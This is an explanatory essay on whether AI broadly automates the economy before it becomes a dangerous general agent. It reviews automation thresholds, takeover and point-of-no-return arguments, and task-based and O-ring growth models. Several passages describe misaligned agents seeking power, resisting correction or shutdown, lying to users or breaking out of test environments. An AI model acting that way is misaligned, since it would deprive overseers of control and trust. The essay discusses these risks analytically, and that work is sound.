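# Will AI transform the economy before or after it becomes a dangerous general agent?

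## What are the two events, and what would it mean for one to come first?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds computer systems to do work that otherwise takes human thought, such as translating a contract or planning an experiment. Discussion of its future centers on two possible events. AI might take over a large part of the work that employers now pay people to do, changing output and employment as much as the industrial revolution did. AI systems might also become able to plan and act on their own, across many domains, well enough to cause a catastrophe. Economists have written mostly about the automation of work, and AI safety researchers mostly about the catastrophe. The two groups use different vocabularies, so it takes some care to say what it would mean for one event to come first.

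### When has AI automated the economy?

Broad automation means that AI performs a large share, by value, of the tasks that employers now pay people to do, across many industries. This definition counts tasks rather than jobs because AI may take over some parts of a job well before others. For example, software may enter an accountant's figures long before it can advise clients against bad decisions.

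The threshold for a "large" share is a matter of choice. Tom Davidson proposed two in a report on the speed of AI progress for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving. He counts cognitive tasks, meaning any part of a workflow that someone could in principle do remotely or that the human brain does. This includes a plumber working out what is wrong with a pipe from its look and sound, but not the purely physical part of the repair. Davidson weights each task by its economic value in 2020 and sets his thresholds at the points where AI could "readily automate" 20% and 100% of the total. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from rearranging their work around the AI and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. "Automate" means that there is also enough computing power to run as many copies of the AI as it takes to replace the people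 doing the tasks.

Davidson admits that 20% is fairly arbitrary. A single success, such as driverless vehicles, might be enough to reach 5%, and by 50% the economy might already be changing on a historic scale. World output was about $100 trillion a year, and about half of it paid for labour, so a fifth of that labour was worth about $10 trillion. This figure is somewhat too high because many tasks have a physical component, and somewhat too low because AI would probably produce more than the people it replaced. By the same arithmetic, 1% of cognitive tasks is worth about half a trillion dollars. When Davidson wrote, estimates of the AI market ran from $10 billion to $100 billion, so he inferred that AI could not yet readily automate even 1%.

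A fixed list of tasks is a simplification, because economies invent new ones. Most people in 1700 worked on the land. Machines have since taken over most of that work, and the workers' descendants found other things to do. A high share also doesn't show what kind of AI is doing the work. Davidson allows that even 100% could come from many narrow systems working together, and thinks his model fits that picture better than a single general system.

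Transformative AI is a more demanding idea. Open Philanthropy has used the term since 2016 for AI that brings about a change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, and found that most newcomers misunderstood it, partly because people speak loosely of a "fourth industrial revolution". In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, an interview by Filan (2021), Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at the foundation, defined it as software that makes the world economy grow ten times faster, doubling every two and a half years instead of every twenty-five. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?* translates this into growth of about 20–30% a year. In the Future of Life Institute's *Ajeya Cotra on forecasting transformative artificial intelligence*, Cotra explained that she based the factor of ten on history, since growth was roughly 0.1% a year before the industrial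 revolution and roughly 1% after it. Like Davidson, she leaves open whether one system or a collection of them would cause this growth.

The two yardsticks differ greatly. An extra $10 trillion would raise the level of world output by about 10%, whereas transformative AI would raise it by roughly 20–30% every year. Paul Christiano also uses growth to define a "slow takeoff". In his criterion, which AI Impacts quotes, world output doubles over a full four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

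The tenfold acceleration in Cotra's definition, as quoted in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (Kokotajlo, 2020), assumes that people use the software everywhere it would be profitable. On that reading, transformative AI can exist before growth has changed at all. In Coefficient Giving's definition, the AI actually drives the growth. Someone who predicts that transformative AI will arrive in a given year may therefore be predicting when the software will be invented or when growth will accelerate.

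### When is an AI system dangerous?

A narrow tool is an AI system, such as a translation program, that does a bounded task on request and leaves goals, coordination and checking to people. A general agent pursues goals over long periods in many domains without step-by-step human direction. For example, a company could tell it to open a business in a new country and leave the work to it. Dangerous general agency is the level at which a general agent could cause a catastrophe or escape human correction, either because it is misaligned (it pursues objectives its makers did not intend) or because somebody misuses it.

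The best-known account of what such a system would need is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), which names three properties. The first, advanced capability, means outperforming the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, military or business strategy, and persuasion. Many smaller systems working together can meet this condition. The second, agentic planning, means making and carrying out plans in pursuit of objectives, based on a model of the world. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, plans in this sense, but a thermostat does not. A language model doesn't qualify just because it can write an excellent business plan on request; it would have to choose its own outputs by such planning.

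The third property is strategic awareness. The model the system plans with must represent, with reasonable accuracy, the effects of gaining and keeping power over people and the physical world. Carlsmith's rough test is whether the system could work out, about as well as a human can, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off, and whether it uses that same model when it plans. AlphaGo fails this test because its model covers only the game of Go.

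Carlsmith deliberately set this bar low because he wanted conditions that any dangerous system would have to meet. He accepts that some systems meeting them would pose little threat, and he doubts that any capability threshold is both necessary and sufficient. Dangerous general agency therefore requires more than his minimum. It also requires more persistence, because his definition of planning covers a system that plans for the length of one game and then stops.

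Planning and awareness matter because they affect how hard it is to recover after something goes wrong. Carlsmith observes that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it is not trying to spread. A capable agent with the wrong objectives would have a reason to resist correction, since power and continued operation help with almost any objective. A system that does not seek power can still do great harm, but people can notice the harm and switch the system off.

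An agent with the three properties won't necessarily behave this way. In a later essay Carlsmith added conditions on motive and incentive. The system must care about outcomes far enough ahead for power to be worth acquiring. An agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task, for example, has little use for stolen computers. Seizing power must also look better to the system than its best alternative, even after it considers the chance of failure and anything it dislikes about the means. Carlsmith thinks existing AI agents already meet many of the conditions on planning and motive, but he finds the case for the incentive condition much less clear. He also thinks people can probably get a lot of useful intellectual work out of systems that aren't dangerous in this way, in which case AI could transform the economy before it becomes a dangerous agent.

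Catastrophic misuse of a narrow tool is separate from both events. Suppose a terrorist uses a protein-design program to design a pathogen. The terrorist still chooses the goal, plans the attack and evades the police. Such a catastrophe could come before either broad automation or dangerous general agency. The obvious defences, such as access controls and ordinary policing, act on people. If the terrorist instead gives the whole project to a general agent that plans and carries it out over months, the case counts as dangerous general agency.

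The term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) is of little help here because it tends to combine the two events. OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in the newsletter *Planned Obsolescence*). This definition requires both autonomy and economic performance, but the question is which comes first. Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, proposes a clearer milestone, a population of AI systems that could survive and grow indefinitely without humans. That milestone would probably come after both events, since such a population would have to run its own power stations and chip factories.

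### Four dates

AI can acquire an ability well before the ability has consequences, so each event has two dates. Economic capability arrives when AI could readily automate some chosen share of tasks, and economic effect arrives when that automation shows up in output, wages or employment. The deployment lag is the delay between an AI being able to do a task and its wide use for that task. Dangerous capability arrives when a system with dangerous general agency exists, perhaps only inside the company that built it. The second date for this event is the point of no return, after which people have lost most of their ability to prevent an AI catastrophe.

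The standard statement of this idea is Daniel Kokotajlo's *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*. Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, argues that the date that matters is the point of no return, when people working to reduce the risk can no longer reduce it much. That may be years before any AI controls anything, and he thinks it may well come before economic growth picks up. In one of his three examples, a superhuman agent is still contained, but nobody knows how to align it and rival developers will soon release their own. In another, weak and narrow systems have spread through the economy and earn so much money that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow down. In the third, persuasion tools have damaged public reasoning so badly that governments cannot take the risk seriously. Only the first example involves a dangerous agent, so the point of no return can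 pass before dangerous capability arrives. It may also be a gradual loss of influence with no single date.

Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, draws the line more narrowly, at the point where humans would no longer have a plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. Kokotajlo's line will often fall earlier, so two people who use different lines may disagree about the order even if they agree about every event.

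The timeline below uses invented numbers. Its two columns differ only in how fast businesses adopt AI.

| Date | What has happened | Slow adoption | Fast adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic capability | AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks | Year 0 | Year 0 |
| Dangerous capability | A developer has a system with dangerous general agency | Year 3 | Year 3 |
| Point of no return | People have lost most of their ability to prevent a catastrophe | Year 5 | Year 5 |
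| Economic effect | Growth and employment figures plainly show the automation | Year 8 | Year 2 |

In both columns, the economic capability comes three years before the dangerous one. With fast adoption, the effects come in the same order, and the statistics move three years before the point of no return. With slow adoption, they move three years after it. An adoption time of four years would give a mixed result, because the statistics would move after the dangerous system exists but a year before the point of no return.

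Let *E* and *D* be the dates of economic and dangerous capability. Let *a* be the deployment lag between economic capability and its effect, and *b* the delay between dangerous capability and the point of no return. The economic effect comes first when *E* + *a* < *D* + *b*. Even if economic capability arrives first, its effect therefore comes second when *a* exceeds *b* by more than *D* − *E* years. In Kokotajlo's examples without a dangerous agent, the point of no return comes before *D*, so *b* is negative and the condition is harder to meet.

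The answer also depends on the threshold for broad automation. In setting out the strongest case for rapid progress, Davidson judges that AI able to give clear warning of misalignment probably arrives after the 20% mark, and that AI able to kill everyone if misaligned probably arrives before the 100% mark. If he is right, broad automation comes first with a 20% threshold and second with a 100% threshold, on the same facts. His median estimate of the time between the two marks is only three years, and his model leaves out deployment lags.

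Alexander's estimates of the delays show how close together the two events could be. Starting from AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, he gives even odds that AI will clearly surpass the top human geniuses in most fields within four years, and even odds that it will actually be doing half of knowledge work within ten. His median for the point of no return is also ten years, but he calls that figure a hand-wavey combination of the others, so the tie mostly reflects uncertainty. Still, his median for superhuman ability comes six years before his median for AI doing half of knowledge work.

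### Why the order matters

If economic upheaval reliably came first, governments and the public would have a reason to take AI seriously while the systems were still weak enough to correct. They could also learn from milder failures, which Carlsmith calls "warning shots", such as when developers catch a comparatively weak agent lying to its users or breaking out of a test environment. The earlier such a failure happens, the easier the system is to control and the more time researchers have to work on the cause. If dangerous capability came first, a government that waited for growth figures to change before acting could be too late.

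Economic upheaval and warning shots are different signals, however, and either can occur without the other. A finance minister could learn a good deal about translation software from mass unemployment among translators, but almost nothing about whether an agent would resist being switched off. Alexander puts the chance of a real warning shot before the point of no return at 50%. He defines a real warning shot as an AI disaster or near-disaster as frightening as the September 11 attacks or the arrival of COVID.

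The dispute therefore involves two questions. The first is whether a large economic impact requires general agents or can come from narrow tools. If tools are enough, the economy could change a great deal while nothing dangerous in Carlsmith's sense exists, and the gap between the events could be long. If the work requires agents that plan for weeks and understand the organisations around them, much the same abilities drive both events, and their order depends on thresholds and delays. The second question is whether economic change would be a reliable warning. It would have to come early enough before the point of no return for people to act on it, and they would have to learn something from it about dangerous agents as well as about jobs.

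## How much growth can partial automation produce?

Suppose a bakery buys a machine that can ice any number of cakes in a second. The bakery's sales rise only a little, because people still have to bake and deliver the cakes. Economists who expect modest growth from AI think the whole economy works in much the same way, with total output limited by the pace of the essential work that people still do.

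### A model made of tasks

Economists study this question with a task-based model, in which people or machines do each of many tasks and the results combine into output. Joseph Zeira began this line of work in 1998, and Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed it from 2018. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses a recent version of the model to measure past automation and simulate what AI might do.

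Within any one task, people and machines are interchangeable, and a firm picks whichever costs less per unit of work. Let *w* be the hourly wage, *r* the hourly cost of a machine, and *p* and *m* the units of the task that a worker and a machine complete in an hour. The firm uses the machine when *r*/*m* is no greater than *w*/*p*. For example, a clerk who earns $30 an hour and processes ten insurance claims an hour costs $3 a claim. Software that costs $8 an hour and processes two claims an hour costs $4 a claim, so the clerk keeps the work. If an upgrade lets the software process four claims an hour, its cost falls to $2 a claim and the firm switches, although the clerk is still more than twice as fast.

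If the software improves gradually, the firm switches when both options cost $3, and the switch itself saves nothing. The savings come afterwards, because the software keeps getting faster while the clerk doesn't. In the model, automation helps mainly by moving work from people to machines, which improve more quickly.

The tasks then combine into total output, *Y*:

Y = (Σ αᵢ Yᵢ^q)^(1/q), where q = (σ − 1)/σ

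Here *Y*ᵢ is the amount of task *i* and αᵢ is its importance. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If a task becomes 10% cheaper relative to the rest, firms use roughly 10σ% more of it relative to the rest. When σ is 1, the extra use offsets the lower price, so the task's share of spending stays the same. When σ is below 1, the share shrinks. When σ is 0, tasks combine in fixed proportions, as in a recipe where extra flour cannot replace the eggs.

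If σ is below 1, every task is essential, meaning that output is zero if any one task is left undone, and finite even if one task is done in unlimited amounts. A weak link is an essential task that improves slowly and so limits total output. (O-ring production applies a similar idea to quality, with one badly done step spoiling the others.) Jones (2026) illustrates this with computing in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, an essay for general readers. A desktop computer gives its owner about 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but the owner isn't 100 million times more productive. The computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

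### What unlimited cognitive work would be worth

The model gives a simple formula for the most extreme kind of partial automation, in which AI makes some tasks unlimited and leaves the others as they were. Let *A* be the amount of the tasks that AI takes over and *R* the amount of the rest, with weights *a* and *b*:

Y^q = a·A^q + b·R^q

In a competitive market, each group's share of spending equals its share of the sum on the right. If the tasks that AI takes over account for a share *s* of spending, the rest therefore contribute 1 − *s* of the total. Because σ is below 1, the exponent *q* is negative, so the first term falls to zero as *A* grows without limit. Only the second term remains:

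Y(new)^q = (1 − s) · Y(old)^q

Raising both sides to the power 1/*q* gives the gain in output:

Y(new)/Y(old) = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

The table applies the formula to several shares and several values of σ. Each entry is output after automation as a multiple of output before it.

| Share of spending on the automated tasks | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
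| One third | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.50 | 3.38 |
| One half | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2.00 | 8.00 |
| 90% | 1.78 | 2.68 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 99% | 3.16 | 7.20 | 100 | 1,000,000 |

Software makes up about 2% of American GDP, so perfect, unlimited software would raise output by less than 1% at σ = 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, and by 2% at σ = 0.5. Cognitive work makes up a much larger share. About two thirds of GDP goes to labour, and Jones and Tonetti suppose that half of this pays for work people could do remotely at a computer. Making that third of the economy infinitely productive would multiply output by about 1.19 at σ = 0.3, by 1.5 at σ = 0.5 and by 3.4 at σ = 0.75.

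A gain of 19% is large by the standards of economic policy, but it happens only once. Spread over ten years, it would add about 1.8 percentage points a year to growth, which would then fall back. On these assumptions, growth would stay far below the 20–30% a year expected of transformative AI. The tasks covered by Davidson's 20% mark for broad automation are worth about a tenth of world output, but at σ = 0.3, unlimited amounts of them would raise output by less than 5%.

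AI could become a dangerous general agent before it transforms the economy. Scientific research, hacking and strategy are all cognitive work, so an AI system could outdo people at all of them while the economy was only a fifth larger than before. Modest growth would therefore be poor evidence that AI was still weak.

The headline figure depends heavily on σ. In slides presented in January 2026, Jones and Tonetti used a σ of 0.5, which gave a 50% gain from automating the same third of GDP. By March they had lowered σ to 0.3, which reduced the gain to 18% (19% with more careful rounding).

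Conversable Economist, a blog by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, also gives 19% as the gain from replacing all cognitive labour, but puts that labour at 50% of economic inputs. As the table shows, replacing half of inputs gives a 19% gain if σ is 0.2. At σ = 0.3, the gain would be 35%. Bayesian Investor, a blog that criticised the Jones and Tonetti paper in July, reports that the version available then used σ = 0.2. Jones therefore probably changed both the input share and σ, and the changes happened to leave the gain at 19%.

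The formula could also understate the gain, because it holds labour on the remaining tasks fixed, as if everyone whom AI replaced stopped working. Suppose instead that they all moved to the remaining human tasks and were as productive as the people already doing them. Cognitive work, other human work and machines each account for a third of GDP in the example, so labour on those tasks would double. Output would then be (1/3 + 2^q/3)^(1/q) times its old level, a gain of about 48% at σ = 0.3. Few accountants could do an electrician's job well straight away, so the true gain probably lies between 19% and 48%. Jones and Tonetti do let workers move between tasks in their simulations of the future.

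### Why the last weak links matter so much

The bottom rows of the table show that at σ = 0.3, automating the first 90% of the economy multiplies output by 2.7. Each further tenfold cut in the human share, such as from 10% to 1%, multiplies output by 2.7 again. The formula gives infinite output only at 100% automation.

The jump happens because an economy can turn its output into more machines but not into more people. As long as even one essential task needs human labour, the supply of people and their skill at that task limit the rest of the economy. Extra machines on the other tasks add less and less, and spending shifts towards the work that people still do, a shift economists call Baumol's cost disease. Jones and Tonetti assume that people get better at their tasks by 0.5% a year. If some tasks always need people, output per person eventually grows no faster than that, however good the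 machines become.

If machines can do every task, output depends on machines alone. Twice as many machines then make twice as much, including twice as many new machines. Research also makes each machine more productive, so the growth rate keeps rising. Mathematically, income becomes infinite on a particular date. A real economy would reach other limits first, such as land, energy and raw materials, but it could grow very fast before it reached them.

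The last tasks to be automated may look minor beforehand. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people may still do for several decades include helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten classroom. None of these is a large part of GDP now, but they would take up a growing share of spending as everything else became cheap.

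### What past automation did for growth

Economists have used task models for years, but few have measured how much automation contributed to growth. Jones and Tonetti set out to do so for American private business since 1950 and for five separate industries. They had official statistics on output, labour, capital and total factor productivity (TFP), which is the output growth left over after counting increases in labour and capital. Those statistics don't show what share of tasks machines had taken over.

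To fill that gap, they used Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that searches and summarises sources, to list tasks that had been essential to each sector for decades and estimate how far machines had taken over each one at different dates. By these estimates, machines did a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Each year, they took over about 1.7% of the tasks people still did.

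They also had to assume that the tasks firms automate next use at least as much labour, on average, as the other tasks that people still do. In support, they cite Moravec's paradox. Chess is hard for people and easy for machines, whereas walking and seeing, which people evolved over millions of years to do well, are hard for machines. Machines therefore tend to take over the tasks at which people are least productive.

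On this basis, machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. To estimate automation's contribution, Jones and Tonetti imagined that firms had stopped handing new tasks to machines in 1950 while the existing machines kept improving at the same pace. At least 87% of TFP growth between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared. As looms and tractors improved, they would have become so cheap that hardly any spending went to them, and growth would have been limited by the tasks people still did.

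The same accounts suggest why so much automation produced such steady growth. In the model, the productivity of labour grows by the automation rate divided by 1 − σ, plus a small amount from other sources. With an automation rate of 1.7% and σ = 0.3, automation contributes 2.4% a year, and the other sources subtract 0.1%. The total of 2.3% matches the data because Jones and Tonetti calculated the other sources as the remainder. But the equation does show that a constant rate of automation gives constant growth, so growth can speed up only if automation does.

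The weakest part of the exercise is the language model's estimate of the historical automation rate. If the true rate were half that estimate, the guaranteed gap between machines and people would shrink from 3.6 points to 0.1. In their January 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results. The results also depend on σ. The share of growth lost by freezing automation falls to 57% at σ = 0.1 and rises to 134% at σ = 0.5; the latter would mean that productivity had fallen.

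### Two simulated futures

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. Output funds research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks in both production and research, raising output again. They use two calibrations. In the first, AI continues the historical pattern, with machines improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. In the second, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where the gap was 9.5 percentage points.

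Their numbers have changed with each draft, and the latest are in the slides for a talk Jones gave in May 2026. If AI continues the historical pattern, income per person is 4% above its previous trend by 2040 and 15% above it by 2060. (The 2060 figure was 19% in January and 13% in March.) Annual growth rises from 2% to about 3% late in the century. If every industry behaves like computing, growth reaches 7.3% in 2030 and 13% in 2040, when income is about three times its trend. This fast case starts with growth of 4.7%, more than twice the actual American rate, so it is better read as a thought experiment than a forecast.

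For each speed, Jones and Tonetti try three endings. Machines might eventually do everything, people might keep 3% of tasks forever, or the human share might shrink towards zero without reaching it. In the March version of the slow calibration, the first ending leads to explosive growth and the second to growth of about 0.5% a year. But all three follow almost the same path for the next 75 years, so an economist in 2060 with perfect growth data could not tell whether the economy was heading for an explosion or for stagnation.

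In the fast calibration, growth would be obvious, but machines still take about 40 years to eliminate the weak links. In the March version, income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

If the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it, the outcome depends on the strength of the research loop, which Jones and Tonetti summarise in a number Φ. Growth settles at Φ*n*/(1 − Φ) if Φ is below 1, where *n* is the population growth rate, and explodes if Φ is above 1. In March they put Φ at 0.95 for the slow calibration and 2.06 for the fast one. With the population growing by 1% a year, even the slow calibration would eventually produce growth of 19% a year, though only after a very long time.

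The slow calibration is close to the dividing line, Φ = 1. A rough formula in the same paper is Φ ≈ (0.5% + automation rate / (1 − σ)) / 3%, where 3% is the current growth rate of total output, including population growth. Φ passes 1 when the automation rate passes 1.75% a year. The measured rate is 1.7%, but it comes from a language model's reading of economic history, which is not accurate to 0.05 percentage points. The simulations are therefore more informative about the next few decades, when a small change in Φ makes little difference, than about the long run.

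Two earlier forecasts looked only ten years ahead. In 2024, Acemoglu estimated that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth over the following decade, or under 1% in total. That same year, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel disputed some of his empirical choices and estimated 0.7 points a year, or about 7% over the decade, which is more than a third of what the formula gives for unlimited cognitive work at σ = 0.3. Both estimates predate the systems of 2026 and are now useful mainly as a record of how much economists disagreed about the same ten years.

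### Is σ really below 1?

Some evidence that tasks are hard to substitute for one another comes from research on capital and labour. Jones and Tonetti cite a review of many studies that puts the elasticity of substitution between the two at about 0.3, and recent papers with estimates from 0.4 to 0.7. These figures should be upper limits for σ. When labour becomes expensive, firms can use more machines on tasks that are already automated or automate new tasks. The estimates include both responses, but σ includes only the first.

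Spending on computers is more direct evidence. Computers' share of income in American private business was about 3.7% before the dot-com boom and 4.3% at its height. It has fallen to about 3% since 2000, even though computing power has grown enormously. If σ were above 1, firms would have bought so much cheap computing that its share rose.

Together these findings make a good case that σ was below 1 for past technologies, but its exact value is much less certain. Published estimates for capital and labour range from 0.3 to 0.7, which puts the gain from unlimited cognitive work anywhere from 19% to about 160%. Because these estimates are upper limits, the lower part of the range is more plausible, but a forecast that depends on the difference between 0.3 and 0.5 deserves little confidence.

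### Would AI follow the historical trend?

The tasks in Jones and Tonetti's model are ones that people have always done, such as tilling the soil. New technology adds ways of doing them, from hand tools to an ox and plough to a tractor steered by GPS. This approach is practical because adding a new task can easily lower output in a model where every task is essential. They also tried a version with new kinds of goods and found many of the same results.

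A fixed list of tasks could still mislead in either direction. People may invent goods and services that need new human work, which would keep weak links in place for longer. Firms may also redesign production so that a difficult task is no longer necessary. Online shops, for example, didn't need to automate greeting customers at the door. The model can describe this as a new way of serving customers, but its historical automation rate is weak evidence of how often AI will make such redesigns possible.

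Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, accepts the paper as a measurement of the past but doubts that it captures what is new about AI. In the model, a single stock of ideas improves machines at every task. Coey argues that real companies would aim their research at the tasks that hold them back, because those are the most profitable to improve. The objection is fair but less damaging than it first appears, because companies had the same incentive throughout the twentieth century and the measured automation rate already includes their efforts.

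Two of Coey's other suggestions matter more. One is to treat AI systems as digital workers, whose numbers grow with investment instead of with the birth rate. The existing model counts such workers as machines, but they could do a very wide range of tasks, and their supply could grow much faster than that of ordinary equipment. The other is to let people and machines do a task together. The model gives each task entirely to one or the other, so AI never makes a nurse or an electrician better at the parts of the job that remain human. If it did, the weak links would improve faster than 0.5% a year. Coey admits that such extensions are far easier to propose than to build.

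The blog Bayesian Investor challenges the historical trend most directly. Past machines each did one or a few tasks, so automation went task by task and left a long tail of difficult tasks. AI systems now learn in ways that carry over from one task to another. The Jones and Tonetti data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much of this. Bayesian Investor expects robots that can do general labour about as well as a typical person around 2030, and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fast case. On this view, the value of σ soon stops mattering because the remaining weak links will be things like energy, not human labour.

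The model quantifies this disagreement. At the historical rate, machines take about 40 years to take over half of the tasks that people still do. If general-purpose AI and robots did it in ten years, the automation rate would be about 7% a year. Dividing by 1 − σ, as before, gives growth of about 10% a year from automation alone, if labour's share of income held steady. Growth could therefore be much faster than Jones expects even with σ = 0.3, but only if the remaining difficult tasks were automated several times faster than in the past.

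So far, the argument that it will is much stronger for cognitive work than for other work. Bayesian Investor relies heavily on the rapid rise in the length of tasks that AI can complete, as tracked by the evaluation organisation METR, and claims that the pattern will extend to physical work. But METR's tasks are largely software tasks. If AI removed every cognitive weak link at once and no others, the gain would be the one-off 19% to 48% calculated above, plus whatever came from anything AI researchers then invented. Any further gain would depend on robots and on work that people want other people to do. Jones points to self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than twenty years after the American defence research agency DARPA held its 2005 race for them.

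Jones treats the slow path as uncertain. He calls his perspective speculative and expects it to prove wrong "on many dimensions". Kling (2026) quotes this passage from the essay in *ai links 8212026*.

Growth can still be fast when a long tail of tasks remains unautomated. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which data from automated tasks helps machines take over others. Even when machines are on course to do everything, each halving of the share of tasks left to people takes longer than the one before. But once the economy can also reinvest its output in more machines, growth in the model explodes, while wages stagnate.

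## Why does one unreliable step hold back a whole job?

The weak links described so far limit output because people can do only a limited amount of that work. A step can also hold back a job because someone does it badly. In 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart after launch because a rubber seal called an O-ring failed. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, named a model of production after the seal. In the model, a mistake in any task can spoil the product.

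### Quality multiplies

Leaving out capital, output in Kremer's model is:

Y = n · B · q₁ · q₂ · … · qₙ

Each of the *n* tasks has one worker, and *B* is output per worker when nobody makes a mistake. A worker's quality, *q*, is the share of the product's full value that survives that worker's task. A *q* of 0.95 could mean the worker ruins one product in twenty, or that every product loses 5% of its value. If any *q* is zero, the product is worthless.

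Because workers' qualities multiply, firms have a reason to put good workers together. If a product needs two people, two careful workers with a quality of 0.95 and two careless ones with 0.6 make 0.95² + 0.6² = 1.26 good products when paired like with like, but 2 × 0.95 × 0.6 = 1.14 in mixed pairs. The gap always equals the square of the difference in quality, so matched pairs never produce less than mixed ones. A firm that already employs careful people can therefore outbid its rivals for another one, and wages rise steeply with skill. Kremer used this to explain why incomes differ so much between countries, and why a firm that pays well in one occupation tends to pay well in others.

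By the same calculation, replacing a 0.95 worker with a 0.6 machine reduces output by 0.33 of a product if the partner is careful, but only by 0.21 if the partner is careless, so firms with the best staff have the most to lose from unreliable AI.

In the model with σ below 1, adding labour relieves a weak link. A hospital that is short of nurses, for example, can hire more. *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars* uses complementary inputs of this kind to generate 50-fold income gaps between economies. In Kremer's model, adding workers of the same quality doesn't help. The encyclopedia entry *O-Ring Theory* lists among the model's crucial assumptions that a firm cannot replace one high-skill worker with several low-skill ones, such as a steady-handed surgeon with three whose hands shake.

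This difference matters for AI because agents are easy to copy. A company can increase quantity by running a thousand copies of an agent, but if they all make the same mistake, they are no more reliable than one. The least reliable step also limits the quality of the whole job. If AI does nineteen steps perfectly and a person gets the twentieth right 80% of the time, the whole job succeeds 80% of the time.

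### Automating one task changes the case for the next

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) also accounts for the worker's time. In the model, one person divides a fixed number of hours among several tasks whose qualities multiply. When a machine takes over one task, the worker uses the freed hours to do the remaining tasks better, which the paper calls the "focus" mechanism.

Radiologists are a good example. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because software would outperform them within about five years. Ten years later, hospitals still employ radiologists, partly because of licensing rules and legal liability, and partly because the job combines several tasks. A radiologist looks for abnormalities on a scan, compares them with the patient's history, and advises the doctors who will treat the patient.

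The following numbers are invented. A day of this work is worth $1,000 if all three tasks go perfectly. A radiologist who splits the day three ways reaches a quality of 0.6 on each task, so the day is worth 0.6³ × $1,000 = $216. The radiologist reaches 0.7 on each task with only two to do, and 0.9 with only one. A machine for any one task costs $200 a day. The table shows the value of the day's work after paying for the machines.

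| Machine quality | No tasks automated | One task | Two tasks | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | $216 | $143 | $41 | −$257 |
| 80% | $216 | $192 | $176 | −$88 |
| 85% | $216 | $217 | $250 | $14 |
| 90% | $216 | $241 | $329 | $129 |
| 100% | $216 | $290 | $500 | $400 |

Until machine quality reaches about 83%, the hospital does best to buy nothing. Above that, it does best to automate two tasks at once, and automating exactly one is never the best choice. This is bundled adoption, in which use of the machines jumps even though their quality improves smoothly. A manager who tested the machines one at a time at 83% quality would reject each of them, although two together would pay for themselves. At 90% quality, the first machine adds $225 of value before its cost and the second adds $288, because the second improves a job that the first has already made better.

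Pay can rise too. If the radiologist keeps whatever is left after paying for the machines, daily income rises from $216 to $329 when machine quality reaches 90%. An extra percentage point of quality on the remaining task is also worth more, at $8.10 a day compared with $3.60 when the radiologist did everything. A real hospital would keep some of the gain, and competition from other radiologists could reduce the radiologist's share.

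The gain may not last. Even with perfect machines, the hospital keeps the radiologist as long as a machine costs more than $100 a day. Below that price, the hospital automates the third task too, and the radiologist's income disappears. So rising pay in an occupation is weak evidence that the occupation is safe.

### Why adding up exposed tasks can mislead

Economists often estimate the threat to a job by its exposure, the weighted share of its tasks that AI could do. Two of the radiologist's three tasks are exposed once the machines are good enough, so a forecaster who treated exposure as job loss would expect two-thirds of radiologists to lose their jobs. In the example, none do. The radiologist spends the full day on the one remaining task, and the quality of the whole job more than triples. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that indices that add up risk task by task will overstate job losses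 when tasks are complements. They recommend studying where the bottlenecks are and how automation shifts workers' time around them.

Some research cited in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) supports this. It found that higher average exposure to AI reduced demand for labour, but exposure concentrated in a few tasks could increase demand because workers moved to the remaining tasks.

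But the correction doesn't always favour workers. A hospital could have its radiologists use the freed time to handle more patients instead of doing each case better, and employment would then depend on how many more scans doctors ordered. Employers can also move tasks between jobs. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) shows that protecting a bundle of tasks can save the top job while eliminating the less expert role that used to do the automated part. A hospital might keep its senior radiologist, for example, and stop hiring the junior who drafted the reports. Gans finds that when employers can redesign jobs this way, relying on exposure alone can cause errors in either direction.

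### The arithmetic of long tasks

The same multiplication applies to an agent that does a whole job alone. If the job has twenty steps, and the agent gets each one right 95% of the time with independent errors, it completes the job 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36% of the time.

| Success on each step | 20-step job | 100-step job |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |

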